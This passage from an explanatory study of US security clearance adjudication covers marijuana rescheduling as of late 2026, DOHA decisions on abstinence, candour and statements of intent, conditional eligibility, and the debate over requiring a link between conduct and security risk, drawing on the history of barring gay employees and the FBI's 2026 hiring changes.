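Agencies can still set their own limits as employers. In 2021, for example, the FBI cut the time its applicants must have gone without using marijuana from three years to one, and kept a ten-year limit for most other illegal drugs. Someone who fails these hiring conditions may still be eligible for a clearance elsewhere. A lawyer writing for Federal News Network after the December 2025 executive order pointed out that agencies and contractors can also ban their staff from using medical marijuana, whatever its legal status,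 and that breaking such a ban is itself a security concern.

### Marijuana as the law changes

The inference from drug use to a willingness to break rules is weakest for marijuana, because many states have legalised it while the federal government has not. By September 2026, 40 states and Washington, D.C., had legalised medical marijuana, and 24 states and Washington, D.C., allowed adults to use it recreationally, according to the National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026).

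In October 2014 the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that state marijuana laws did not alter the guidelines, and that disregard of the federal ban remained relevant to clearance decisions. In a softer memorandum of 21 December 2021, the Director wrote that past recreational use was still relevant but not "determinative", and that agencies had to weigh it under the whole-person concept. People with clearances were still forbidden to use marijuana.

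In April 2025 DOHA's appeal board wrote that "simple recreational marijuana use no longer holds the same severe negative implications" as use of many other illegal drugs, especially where state law permits it, and that such use sometimes justifies no negative inference about judgement. The board also objected to how hearing judges had treated applicants who took another drug briefly and long ago, which would normally be forgivable, and then smoked marijuana more recently. Judges had been treating the marijuana use as a renewal of the old concern, and so combining two minor histories into one continuous and serious one. The board returned the case to the hearing judge, who issued a new decision three weeks later (Wesley, 2025, *ISCR Case No. 24-00914*).

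Federal drug law then began to change as well. The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules, and marijuana had been in Schedule I, for drugs with no accepted medical use, since 1970. On 18 December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to finish moving it to Schedule III, which includes ketamine and anabolic steroids. The order did not itself reschedule marijuana, as Federal News Network noted, although many outlets reported that it had.

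The first actual change came on 22 April 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) announced an order that immediately moved marijuana products to Schedule III if they were approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or covered by a state medical licence. Recreational marijuana stayed in Schedule I, even though it may contain the same active ingredient (National Law Review, *DOJ Orders Immediate Reclassification of Medical Marijuana Products*, 2026).

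Moving marijuana to Schedule III probably doesn't protect a clearance holder who uses it under a state medical card. The Bond Amendment's ban covers controlled substances in every schedule. It depends on whether the use is lawful, and the Department of Energy's test excuses only use "as prescribed by a licensed physician". Doctors can't prescribe marijuana from a state dispensary, because the FDA has not approved it. The National Law Review's *DOT Stance Firm* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation gave this reason in May 2026 when it refused to let transport workers use a state card to explain away a positive test. That decision doesn't bind clearance adjudicators, but they could easily apply the same reasoning. Someone taking an FDA-approved cannabis medicine on prescription is in a much safer position.

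### The position in December 2026

It is still undecided whether the rest of marijuana will follow. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) held a hearing on the question from 29 June to 15 July 2026. At the end of September, its chief administrative law judge paused the case to consider a Government Accountability Office report, which had found that the FDA lacked formal procedures for evaluating drugs. Angell (2026), in *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*, reported that in October the judge refused to take new testimony but allowed further written arguments.

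Both sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). The judge still has to issue his recommendation, the parties can object to it, and the head of the DEA then decides. Lawsuits are likely after that. Opponents are already challenging the April order, and in late November they asked the D.C. Circuit to reverse it (Reisman, 2026, *Anti-Pot Coalition Says DOJ's Rescheduling Is Fatally Flawed*).

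For now, recreational drug use is a federal offence even where state law allows it, and a current user cannot hold a clearance. Past users can get one, and occasional use that was legal under state law counts against them less than it did ten years ago.

A bill pending in Congress would replace the 2021 approach, which treats past marijuana use as "relevant but not determinative", with an instruction to disregard it. Angell (2026), in *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances*, described the Cannabis Users' Restoration of Eligibility (CURE) Act, which the Democrat Jamin Raskin and the Republican Zachary Nunn introduced in September 2026. It would stop agencies from refusing people federal jobs or clearances because of past marijuana use, and would offer relief to those who have already lost out.

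### A weekly user in a legal state

*ISCR Case No. 25-00953*, which Foreman decided on 10 June 2026, shows how much of the old reasoning is still used. The applicant was 29 and had worked for a government contractor since finishing college in 2019. He had smoked marijuana every week since July 2014, buying it from dispensaries in a state where it was legal. He had also taken psilocybin mushrooms once or twice a year, at concerts and on weekends away, and had tried LSD once at a music festival and hated it.

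He disclosed this drug use himself on his application in October 2024, and added details in an interview and written answers. He said marijuana helped him sleep, he enjoyed it with friends, and he planned to keep using it. He also said he would "probably" take mushrooms again if someone offered them. He said he had never felt he was doing anything wrong, though he knew federal law still banned marijuana. If a clearance required him to stop, he said, he would do so and take frequent drug tests.

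Foreman applied three of the disqualifying conditions: substance misuse, illegal possession, and intent to continue. Citing the appeal board's 2025 ruling, he accepted that marijuana use in a legal state needs a careful look at the facts, and he credited the applicant for his honesty. But the applicant had kept smoking after he joined an employer with a strict drug policy, after he applied for a clearance, and after the government notified him that his use was a problem. His last known use was in May 2025, about a week before he signed his written answers. Foreman called this "casual indifference" to federal law and refused the clearance.

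Foreman's decision rests almost entirely on rule-breaking, and none of his reasons concerns impairment. The applicant said that marijuana had never affected him badly, and Foreman identified no accident, missed work or careless talk to contradict this. Under the ODNI reviewers' questions on escalation and motive, an adjudicator could also have asked a lot about the eleven years of weekly use, partly as a sleep aid.

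The applicant offered to stop, but he was already ignoring his employer's drug policy. That weakens the sympathetic reading of his offer, which is that he distinguished between a federal law that nobody around him obeyed and a condition of his job, which he promised to respect, as plenty of reliable people do with speed limits. He also had many months to back up his offer. He chose a decision on the written record over a hearing, received the government's file in March 2026, and sent in nothing: no drug test, no signed statement of intent, not even a letter saying that he had quit. Since he had the burden of proof, it is difficult to see how Foreman could have decided otherwise. The mushrooms, which remained in Schedule I, would have been a problem in any case.

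### What is left when the rule changes

If the DEA moves all marijuana to Schedule III, or Congress legalises it, an applicant who smoked it in 2024 will still have broken the law at the time. The ODNI reviewers took this view of crime generally, and judged lawbreakers by the rules in force when and where they acted. If adjudicators use past drug use to judge whether someone obeys rules he dislikes, a later change in the law is not new evidence about him.

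Breaking a rule is good evidence of a disregard for rules only if people who respect rules mostly follow it. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 applicants are careless about rules and 900 are careful. Where police enforce the marijuana ban, 30 of the careless and 27 of the careful might use marijuana anyway. More than half of the users would then be careless, so an adjudicator would have good reason to worry about any one of them. Where dispensaries sell marijuana openly, 60 of the careless and 360 of the careful might use it. Only one user in seven would then be careless, hardly more than the one in ten among all applicants.

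The inference can therefore fade while the federal ban remains law, and to a large extent this has probably happened. Even in the 2009 survey, about two in five Americans aged 12 or over had tried marijuana or hashish. The appeal board's "commonsense understanding" of marijuana amounts to the same point, though it doesn't rely on figures.

Drug use is stronger evidence against people who already hold clearances. They know the rule, many have signed an acknowledgement of it, and they can expect to lose their jobs for breaking it. Careful people in that position mostly comply, so the ones who don't still stand out. This is true whatever the drug's schedule. If an agency forbade its staff to use a legal substance, an employee who secretly used it would show the same willingness to break a security rule he had accepted. The contractor in Rotman's case and Wesley's airman both broke a rule they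 had accepted, unlike a student who smoked in Colorado two years before he thought of applying for a clearance.

Impairment is the only concern that does not depend on the law, since marijuana has the same effects after the April order as before it. If marijuana becomes fully legal, adjudicators could handle it as they already handle alcohol under Guideline G, where they ignore a glass of wine with dinner and ask about arrests, missed work and failed treatment.

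## How adjudicators weigh rehabilitation, candour and promises

Many applicants admit most of what the government alleges, so their cases depend on the mitigating conditions, and usually on showing that something has changed since the conduct. The weekly marijuana smoker whom Foreman refused in June 2026 had offered to stop, but he sent no evidence that he had stopped.

### What counts as an answer

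The passage of time is the most common mitigating factor. Nine of the 13 guidelines in the text that the Department of Energy reprinted include some version of a condition that applies if the conduct happened so long ago, so rarely or in such unusual circumstances that it is unlikely to recur and casts no doubt on the person's current reliability. The other four guidelines cover foreign ties, outside activities and mental health, where adjudicators mostly consider the person's present situation.

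Under most guidelines, the conduct must be unlikely to recur *and* must cast no doubt on the person. The drug and alcohol guidelines use "or" instead, so on a literal reading a former drug user only has to show that he is unlikely to start again. None of the judges in the cases below relied on that difference.

Several other answers appear under more than one guideline:

| Answer | Guidelines | What the applicant has to show |
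|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement and action | E, G, H | He admits the problem and has done something about it |
| Treatment | D, G, H, I | He has completed a programme or is following one, in some cases with a favourable prognosis |
| An outside cause | F, H, J | Job loss, illness or coercion lay behind the conduct |
| Making good | F, J | He is repaying debts, has made restitution or has complied with probation |
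| No more leverage | D, E | Nobody can now use the conduct to blackmail him |

Guideline K also treats a good response to counselling or retraining as mitigating. No guideline lists character references as a mitigating condition, but judges consider them under the whole-person concept. A good employment record does count as evidence of rehabilitation from crime. If the person already holds a clearance, adjudicators also ask whether he reported the problem himself, answered questions truthfully and sought help.

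### Showing that drug use has stopped

Besides the mitigating condition about time, Guideline H has one for applicants who admit their drug use, show what they have done about it and have established a pattern of abstinence. SEAD 4 gives three examples of supporting evidence: dropping friends who use drugs, avoiding the places where the applicant used them, and signing a statement of intent to abstain. It sets no minimum period of abstinence.

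In *ISCR Case No. 25-00391*, Ross (2026) granted a clearance to a 27-year-old engineer who had strong evidence of rehabilitation. The engineer had used marijuana about 60 times before he started work for a defence contractor in 2020, and about nine times afterwards, while he held a clearance. He stopped in June 2021. At his hearing in August 2025, he produced a signed statement of intent, several negative drug tests and excellent reviews from a supervisor who knew about the allegations. He had taken a marijuana awareness course and avoided gatherings where people used the drug. He also said that marijuana had done lasting harm to two close friends, which gave him a reason beyond his job to stay off it.

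The engineer took the drug tests only after the government had raised its concerns, and an applicant with a good lawyer can gather papers like these fairly quickly. His four years of abstinence were the best part of his case because nobody can build that record at short notice.

Cefola (2026) refused a clearance to the applicant in *ISCR Case No. 25-00986*, who had much less evidence in his favour. He had smoked marijuana 500 to 600 times over ten years, most recently on 10 September 2025, the day he answered the government's statement of reasons. By his hearing in March 2026 he had gone six months without it and passed one random test, but his wife still smoked it in front of him and his brother-in-law had been his supplier. Cefola held the record open for another four weeks, and the applicant sent in three good performance reviews but no statement of intent.

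Not every judge requires applicants to stop seeing friends who use drugs. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00688*, Foreman (2026) granted a clearance to a man whose friends still used marijuana, remarking that their use was "not surprising" where the drug is legal.

Under Guideline H, treatment counts only if the applicant finishes a prescribed programme, including any aftercare, without a relapse and with a favourable prognosis from a qualified medical professional. The prognosis is valuable because it comes from someone with clinical training, which adjudicators generally lack. Patchy attendance can hurt an applicant's case. ClearanceJobs described an applicant with a pornography addiction who went to a recovery group irregularly, had no sponsor and relapsed several times, including while adjudicators were considering his clearance.

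Practitioners have rules of thumb for how long applicants should go without marijuana. ClearanceJobs' *DoD Taking a Newly Aggressive Approach on Marijuana in Some Cases* (2022) advised people who had used marijuana after holding a clearance to wait at least 12 months before reapplying, and to make visible changes such as taking up exercise. The ClearanceJobs Blog's *An Empty Promise to DOHA to Not Smoke Weed in the Future* suggests that a few months and a stated intention to quit are enough for people who have never been cleared. Judges don't have to follow either figure. In a case that ClearanceJobs (2014) reported, an applicant lost because of his earlier history, despite almost three years without marijuana and a letter of intent.

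### The statement of intent

In a statement of intent, the applicant declares that he will abstain from all drug involvement and substance misuse, and acknowledges that any future involvement "is grounds for revocation" of his eligibility. William Henderson, a retired federal investigator who writes for ClearanceJobs, recommends attaching the statement to the original questionnaire. He thinks it can persuade an undecided adjudicator, or give a sympathetic one the justification he needs, but probably won't change the mind of one who is inclined to refuse.

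A cleared person who uses illegal drugs can lose his clearance whether or not he has signed an agreement, so the agreed penalty adds less than it seems to. But signing removes the excuse of not knowing the rule and makes any later drug use a broken promise. In the Department of Energy's *PSH-25-0204* (2026), a clearance holder had agreed to have no involvement with illegal drugs and had accepted that he could lose his clearance if he broke the agreement "even once". He tested positive for methamphetamine in May 2025, and the department decided against him in February 2026.

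Judges give a promise little weight because it is easy to make. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of 100 applicants have given up drugs and 40 have not. If 57 of the 60 and 34 of the 40 sign a statement, 63 percent of the signers have given up, hardly more than the 60 percent among all applicants. Only three of the nine who don't sign have given up, so an adjudicator learns much more from a refusal than from a signature. If 54 of the 60 but only 12 of the 40 get through a year of random drug tests, about 82 percent of those who pass have given up.

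DOHA's appeal board has reasoned similarly for decades, though without the calculations. Under older guidelines, which required a "demonstrated intent" not to abuse drugs, the board agreed with the government that an applicant had stated such an intent but had not demonstrated it. In a Department of Defense (2018) appeal decision, the board criticised a hearing judge for not explaining why she found an applicant's recent promise conclusive.

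Adjudicators give even less weight to a promise from someone who has broken one before. The applicant in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 24-02290* (2025) told an investigator in 2009 that he had given up marijuana and would not use it again. He got his clearance that October, but used marijuana again from 2014 until November 2023. When the hearing judge ruled in August 2025, the applicant had abstained for 21 months and had again promised not to use it. The judge credited the abstinence but discounted the promise, and the appeal board upheld the refusal.

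Hogan (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 24-02111*, took the same approach to a technician who had held a clearance since 2015. In December 2023 he wrote on a form that he did not intend to use marijuana in future, but he used it until April 2024. Hogan gave "less weight" to a formal statement he signed in October 2025 because of the earlier one. He had also completed six counselling sessions and a drug awareness class, and a supervisor testified in writing that he had always followed the procedures for opening and closing the secure laboratories where he worked. The supervisor's account is direct evidence of how the technician protects secrets, and Hogan arguably gave it too little weight. She concluded it was too soon to know whether he would keep his word.

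Judges don't always agree on what form the promise must take. Foreman accepted written answers to the government's questions as a statement of intent, while Cefola counted the lack of a signed statement against a man who, at the hearing, had withdrawn his plan to keep smoking. In January 2025 the appeal board returned a case to another DOHA judge partly because of how that judge had treated a missing statement. By the appeal it is too late to sign a statement, as one applicant offered to do, because the board cannot consider new evidence.

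### Why candour matters so much

SEAD 4 treats dishonesty during vetting more severely than most other conduct. Under Guideline E, on personal conduct, someone who refuses to give investigators full and truthful answers will "normally" be turned down, whereas most of the conduct listed elsewhere only "may be disqualifying". The guideline also covers deliberately leaving facts off a questionnaire and misleading an employer, an investigator or a doctor advising on the case.

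An honest mistake doesn't count as falsification. In November 2024, the technician in Hogan's case gave wrong dates for his drug use on a government chart, but he had already given an investigator a fuller account, so Hogan found that the errors were not deliberate.

Adjudicators have a practical reason to put candour first, since much of the evidence for the other mitigating conditions is the applicant's own word. In a drug case, he tells them when he last used the drug, how often, and whether he still sees the friends who supplied it. If he has lied about any of this, they have little reason to believe his account of his recovery.

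Lying to investigators is also closer than drug use to the conduct that adjudicators fear. Hogan wrote that the government cannot rely on people who lie in the clearance process to report a security violation. This is one of the adjudicators' better inferences because the two situations are similar. Someone who lies on the form to keep his job may still protect secrets, but reporting his own lost document would also require him to admit a fault that could get him fired.

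SEAD 4 gives credit to an applicant who makes a "prompt, good-faith" effort to correct a false answer before anyone confronts him with the facts. Once he has been caught, a confession reveals little about his honesty. The technician had admitted to a single use of marijuana on his December 2023 form, then told an investigator in April 2024 that he had used it 10 to 20 times. Hogan ruled that a correction after four months was not prompt. This seems strict, because many applicants would see the interview as the natural time to correct the form, but the technician had kept using marijuana in the meantime.

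A lie about old drug use can do more damage than the drug use itself. The ClearanceJobs Blog's *Security Clearance Denial* describes a man who hid his marijuana use on two questionnaires and received access based on his answers. The judge found that the drug use was minor and mitigated by the passage of time, but refused him because he had concealed it. Past drug use matters less each year, but every new form on which an applicant denies it gives adjudicators another reason to doubt him.

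### One applicant with time, another with candour

*ISCR Case No. 24-00519* (Hyams, 2026) concerned a 33-year-old former Marine captain who had taken kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects, from 2015 to December 2019. He first took it for back pain, after working out that the Marines' drug tests would not detect it. He then spent about seven weeks in a treatment centre, where he told staff on arrival that he had also used cocaine, MDMA, psilocybin mushrooms, marijuana and several prescription drugs without a prescription. According to the centre's records, he had given up everything except kratom and prescribed medicines by 2015. But when the government asked him about the other drugs in May 2024, he wrote that he had "never" used them.

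Hyams ruled on 27 April 2026 that the applicant had mitigated the drug concern. Any use of the other drugs had ended more than ten years earlier, and the applicant had not taken kratom for six years. Hyams thought the applicant was unlikely to use drugs again, even though he had not signed a statement of intent, had turned down the outpatient treatment the centre recommended, and had been arrested for suspected drink-driving in June 2025.

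Hyams found, however, that the applicant had failed to mitigate the personal conduct concern raised by his "never". The applicant said he had invented the drug history while hypomanic, an abnormally elated state in which he had also told a psychiatrist that he had found a cure for cancer. Hyams called this explanation plausible but self-serving, and observed that patients tend to be more open with the people treating them.

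The applicant also lost on psychological conditions. A government psychologist had given him a guarded prognosis in October 2023. He disputed her findings and described weekly therapy and monthly psychiatric appointments, but he submitted no treatment records or recent evaluation. Hyams wanted a longer, documented record of stability.

Admitting in 2024 to the old drug use would probably not have harmed the applicant, since Hyams was willing to forgive it if it had happened. The psychological concern would have remained, however, so the denial was not the only reason he lost. He may also have been telling the truth, since a psychiatrist did diagnose bipolar disorder at about that time. But he had the burden of proof, and he offered no evidence from that psychiatrist or anyone else to support his story.

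Foreman (2025), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00447*, faced almost the reverse problem. The applicant, a 39-year-old test specialist, admitted every drug allegation. He told a psychologist on 4 January 2025 that he had used marijuana and cocaine thousands of times and mushrooms hundreds of times. He had last used marijuana about a week earlier and had stopped drinking on 30 December.

Foreman found that time had mitigated only the heroin use, which ended in 2015. He also decided the methamphetamine allegation in the man's favour without explaining why. The government had alleged methamphetamine use only until October 2015, but the man had told the psychologist he last used it about a year before the evaluation. On the other allegations, Foreman had no evidence of new associates, changed surroundings, completed drug treatment or a statement of intent. The psychologist thought that medication was controlling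 the man's schizophrenia, but that his dependence on alcohol and drugs was untreated.

The man received the government's file on 2 June 2025, five months after the evaluation, and never replied. He may have been sober all that time, but Foreman had no way to know this when refusing the clearance on 31 December. Being frank about drug use does not make up for a lack of proven abstinence. Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00958*, likewise refused a clearance over drugs to an applicant who had refuted the personal conduct concern.

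### Similar facts, different results

Two decisions from April 2026 are hard to reconcile. In Foreman's case about friends who still used marijuana, the applicant had held a clearance since 2016. He ate marijuana gummies from about July 2023 until January 2025, when his employer issued a handbook that expressly banned them. He answered "No" to the drug questions on his January 2024 form but admitted his use at an interview in April 2024. Foreman believed his promise to stop, citing his candour from that interview onward and letters from his company's chief operating officer, his pastor and a lawyer friend.

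Two weeks earlier, in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 25-00298* (2026), the appeal board had upheld a refusal for a man in his mid-20s. He had used marijuana while in a position of public trust, until 31 December 2024. Unlike Foreman's applicant, he had disclosed it on his form from the start. The hearing judge, Borgstrom, believed that the man would abstain in future but still refused him. Borgstrom inferred that the man knew marijuana was incompatible with the job, because he had stopped using it for ten months while his employer was hiring him.

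The judges disagreed about how much a believable promise proves. Borgstrom accepted that one applicant's promise showed he would not use marijuana again, but not that it showed he could be trusted to follow rules he disliked. Foreman treated another applicant's promise as enough to settle the case. The appeal board decided only that Borgstrom's view was reasonable, so other judges can still take Foreman's. The evidence also differed, since Foreman's applicant sent in references and Borgstrom's did not respond to the government's file.

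The choice of allegations also matters. The government did not accuse Foreman's applicant of falsifying his form, so he never had to answer that charge under Guideline E.

Even the same judge can treat similar omissions differently. Hogan (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00528*, cleared a 26-year-old who had used marijuana twice, in 2018 and February 2024. About a month after failing a drug test, he denied any drug use on a form. He admitted the failed test four months later, only when an investigator asked about it. Hogan found the denial deliberate but forgave it because the man was a first-time applicant who did not understand how important accuracy was. The technician she refused had come forward about as quickly, but he had used drugs for years while holding a clearance.

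| Decision | Months from last use to hearing judge's decision | Earlier promise broken? | Drug concern mitigated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyams, 24-00519 | 76 | None recorded | Yes |
| Ross, 25-00391 | 56 | Arguably | Yes |
| Hogan, 25-00528 | 27 | No | Yes |
| Hogan, 24-02111 | 22 | Yes | No |
| Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, 24-02290 | 21 | Yes | No |
| Foreman, 25-00688 | 15 | No | Yes |
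| Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, 25-00298 | 13 | No | No |
| Cefola, 25-00986 | 8 | No | No |

Foreman was satisfied after 15 months, while other judges refused applicants after 21 and 22, so time alone does not explain these results. Both of the refused applicants had broken an earlier promise. Ross's engineer may have too, since the government's lawyer was concerned that his marijuana use in the months after he started the job conflicted with his earlier statements about future use. But by then he had abstained for more than four years. Eight decisions are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a broken promise lengthens the wait.

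### Approval with conditions

Adjudicators have options between outright approval and refusal. They can issue a warning when concerns are too minor to justify refusal. If the applicant has answered a more serious concern "partially but not completely", SEAD 4 allows eligibility with conditions such as extra monitoring, limits on access, regular financial statements or counselling. A separate exception, called a deviation, covers gaps in the investigation, such as six months of the past five years that investigators could not check at all.

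DOHA's judges have been able to grant these exceptions since January 2018. The man who had abstained for 21 months asked the appeal board for conditional eligibility, but the board turned him down. He had not requested it at the hearing, and the record contained no proposed security measures or evidence that they would work. He had no lawyer, and an applicant without one may not know that the option exists, let alone that he should design the conditions himself.

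In some ways he was a good candidate. The hearing judge had acknowledged his contributions to the defence industry, and random drug tests could have checked directly whether he kept his promise. But the tests would have addressed only part of the concern, because he had also deliberately hidden his marijuana use during a reinvestigation in about 2016 or 2017.

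## The case for requiring a link between conduct and security risk

Most of the applicants in the drug cases argued that they had changed. Some critics of vetting would first ask what smoking marijuana has to do with keeping secrets. They think the drug use should not count unless there is a link between the two.

The argument for requiring a link is that to refuse a clearance is to claim that the applicant is too likely to lose or betray a secret. If nobody can explain how the conduct would lead to that, the adjudicator is only expressing disapproval. Explaining the link also shows the applicant how to resolve the concern, for example by paying off a debt or telling his wife what a blackmailer could threaten to reveal to her. A stated link can also be shown to be wrong, unlike a general unease about someone's character.

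Adjudicators can already link nearly any misconduct to security by reasoning that someone who breaks one rule may also break the rules on secrets. Critics object that a link this broad excludes nothing. Almost everyone has driven too fast or paid a builder in cash, so officials have to choose which broken rules to pursue, and they will tend to choose the ones they find distasteful. Few of these critics would object in the case of the missing media log, where the link to security is obvious.

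### How strong a link

People who call for a nexus may be asking for quite different things. Take an applicant with $60,000 of gambling debts:

- *A plausible route.* Someone can describe how the debts might lead to harm. He could sell secrets to pay them.
- *An individual route.* There is evidence that this could happen with this person in this post. He still gambles, his creditors are pressing him, and the job would give him something a foreign government would buy.
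- *A measured association.* Data show that people with such debts have in fact leaked more often than people without them.

Anyone with some imagination can supply a plausible route from conduct to security risk. Showing that the route applies to a particular person takes investigation. Measuring an association between the conduct and the risk takes years of records, and the association may hold even if nobody can explain it. The treatment of gay employees is the best test of how much protection each version of the link requirement gives, because for about 40 years American officials were sure of a link that turned out not to exist.

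### Weakness and blackmail

In December 1950 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Clyde Hoey published a report on the employment of homosexuals in government. The subcommittee argued that gay people were unsuitable because they lacked emotional stability and their conduct had weakened their "moral fiber". It also argued that they were security risks because foreign agents could blackmail them. Its main example of blackmail was Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence officer who sold secrets to Russia before the First World War. Later historians have doubted that even Redl was blackmailed, since he took a great deal of money.

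President Eisenhower's 1953 order on federal employment listed "sexual perversion" among the factors that cast doubt on a person's fitness, and agencies forced out thousands of people.

The blackmail argument had some basis at the time. Police arrested gay men, families disowned them and employers sacked them, so many had a secret that they would have gone to great lengths to keep. But the government created much of the blackmailer's leverage itself by dismissing gay employees. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clerk rates the harm of losing friends and family at 30, the harm of losing his career at 50, and the expected harm to himself from spying at 60. Exposure, at 80, would be worse for him than spying, so he may give in to a blackmailer. If his agency promised not to dismiss him, the harm from exposure would fall to 30, and the threat would probably fail.

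As early as 1957, a Navy board under Captain S. H. Crittenden found no sound data showing that gay people were a greater security risk than anyone else. The Navy kept the board's report from the public for about two decades.

### From *Norton* to *High Tech Gays*

Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the Army Map Service dismissed in 1957, later represented other gay people at clearance hearings. He argued that nobody could blackmail a man who was open about being gay. The government could still object that such a man was admitting to a crime, since nearly every state then outlawed sex between men.

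The first big court win for requiring a link concerned a job rather than a clearance. Police stopped Clifford Norton, a budget analyst at NASA, in October 1963 after he had picked up a man near the White House, and NASA dismissed him for immoral conduct. In *Norton v. Macy* (1969), the D.C. Circuit ruled that NASA could not do this merely because the conduct offended it or might embarrass it. Chief Judge David Bazelon required "some reasonably foreseeable, specific connection" between the conduct and the efficiency of the service. NASA could not show one, because Norton did his job well and did not deal with the public. This test comes close to requiring a link between conduct and risk in each individual case. But Bazelon also wrote that the potential for blackmail might justify dismissal where classified material was at stake, so the ruling did not reject the security argument.

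The same court turned to security clearances in *Gayer v. Schlesinger* (1973), which concerned three gay men in dispute with the Department of Defense. It accepted that the department needed a rational link between a man's homosexuality and his ability to protect secrets, but it did not require direct or objective evidence of the link and gave weight to the department's own judgement. This requirement was considerably weaker than the one in Norton's case, though the judges used much the same word for both.

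*Webster v. Doe* (1988) shows how little an agency might think it had to explain. A covert technician at the CIA voluntarily told a security officer that he was gay, which gave up the secret a blackmailer would have relied on. The agency decided that his homosexuality posed a security threat, declined to explain what the threat was, and dismissed him. The Supreme Court let him pursue his constitutional claims, but not his claim that the dismissal violated the statute governing CIA dismissals.

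In *High Tech Gays* (1990), gay workers in Silicon Valley challenged the Department of Defense's practice of investigating gay applicants for longer. A district judge ruled for them, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision. The department had evidence that hostile intelligence services, especially the KGB, targeted gay people. The court thought this justified the longer investigations, even if those services were acting on prejudice. On this reasoning, the government could treat gay Americans as risks because of a Soviet officer's mistaken belief about them, even if none of them had ever given in to pressure.

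President Clinton, not the courts, ended the presumed link between homosexuality and security risk, through Executive Order 12968 in 1995. The order forbids discrimination by sexual orientation in granting access to classified information, and it bars any inference about eligibility "solely on the basis of the sexual orientation of the employee". SEAD 4 repeats the bar in Guideline D, on sexual behaviour. That guideline now looks for crime, compulsive behaviour, public indiscretion and vulnerability to coercion, and most of these conditions describe how the conduct could lead to a security risk. It treats strictly private, consensual and discreet behaviour as mitigating.

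### Why the presumed link failed

The weakness argument was based on little besides the psychiatry of the day, and the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1973. The blackmail argument did not apply to people who were openly gay, and it grew weaker for others as the penalties for exposure became less severe.

The record also gave little support to the theory that gay employees were a security risk because they could be blackmailed. In 1991 Theodore Sarbin, a psychologist working for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, looked at 117 Americans known to have spied since 1945. Six were gay, and none of the six had spied because of blackmail. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, since agencies had been dismissing known gay employees and nobody knew how many remained. But most of those who remained were hiding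 their sexuality, so according to the theory they were the most vulnerable to blackmail.

Requiring a plausible route from conduct to security risk would have protected hardly any gay applicants, because every official who turned one away could state such a route. Requiring a route specific to the individual would have protected Kameny's openly gay clients, at least from the blackmail charge. Requiring a measured association between the conduct and security risk would have protected nearly everyone, if anybody had looked for one in 1950.

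Defenders of the present rules may be right that this was a prejudice of its time, which officials eventually corrected, and that there are stronger grounds for treating debt and drug use as risks. But the error came from writing down what experienced officials believed about a type of person, and the later guidelines relied a good deal on the same method. In 2011, the ODNI reviewers acknowledged that researchers had contributed to both the 1997 guidelines and the 2005 revision, but that neither had involved a comprehensive review of the underlying rationale.

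### The link as DOHA sees it

DOHA's judges do not require the government to prove a link between conduct and security risk in each case. In ISCR Case No. 95-0611, decided in May 1996, the appeal board held that the rules presume "a nexus or rational connection between proven conduct" under any of the criteria and an applicant's suitability, and judges have cited the case ever since. Once the government has proved that an applicant smoked marijuana or failed to pay his taxes, judges presume the link to security under the relevant guideline.

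The board has also adopted the point from *Gayer* that the government needs no direct or objective evidence of nexus. The government also does not have to show that the applicant has ever mishandled a secret. In practice, an applicant who thinks his conduct is irrelevant has to argue this as mitigation, and he bears the burden of proof. He can argue that nobody could use the conduct to pressure him, or that the circumstances were so unusual that it does not reflect on his judgement. He cannot succeed by arguing that Guideline H is mistaken about drug users in general, because a hearing judge has no power to rewrite it.

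The presumption is not absolute. In 2025 the board ruled that marijuana use sometimes supports no negative inference about judgement, which comes close to accepting that conduct can fit the guideline without being linked to security risk. Congress could also remove a presumed link by statute, as the CURE Act would for past marijuana use.

### Waiting for the breach

Adjudicators answer demands for proof by saying that it would come only after the damage was done. The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument in *Adams v. Laird* (1969), and DOHA's appeal board still cites that case for the rule that the government need not wait until someone mishandles classified information before denying them access. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court described clearance decisions as predictions, which supports the same rule.

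The court was right that the government may act before harm occurs. That answers anyone who would require an actual breach, but hardly any critic does. Critics want officials to explain in advance how a particular person's conduct could lead to a breach, and an official can do that when he refuses the clearance. The case is also an awkward one for the court's reply, because Adams, an electronics technician, lost his clearance for having had sex with men, and the government was wrong about where the harm would come from.

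The reply has more force against a demand for measured associations. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 ordinary employees commits a breach, compared with 2 in 1,000 of those with a certain kind of record. Researchers would have to follow about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The government would also have to clear 23,500 people with that record, despite suspecting that they were twice as likely to commit a breach. For rare outcomes such as espionage, adjudicators will therefore often have to act without good data, and critics can reasonably ask for no more than an individual route. Lesser security violations are more common and easier to study.

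### The FBI's rule on prostitution

The FBI had long rejected any job applicant who admitted to paying for sex, but it recently moved partly from this automatic bar to individual judgement. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI moves away from a total ban on applicants* (2026), an Associated Press report from late August, describes new guidance under which the bureau will consider the context for some of these applicants. CBS News' *At the FBI, a history of hiring prostitutes or stealing from employer* traces the change to an internal memo of 16 June 2026.

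The bureau still automatically rejects applicants who paid for sex within the last ten years, did so three or more times, or did so while in a position of trust. CBS News lists public safety, education, health, social work, finance and law as examples of such positions. Its sources also said theft from an employer no longer rules out an applicant if it happened more than three years ago. Felony convictions, domestic violence convictions and failed drug tests remain automatic bars. The FBI applies these hiring rules in addition to SEAD 4.

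The FBI's explanation is that some otherwise suitable people, including members of the armed services, paid for sex in places where it was legal, and that some applicants had themselves been sexually abused. It denies lowering its standards and says that criminal sexual acts still disqualify applicants. Several former agents suspect that the bureau is short of recruits after a wave of firings, resignations and retirements, and Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents FBI agents, told CBS News the same.

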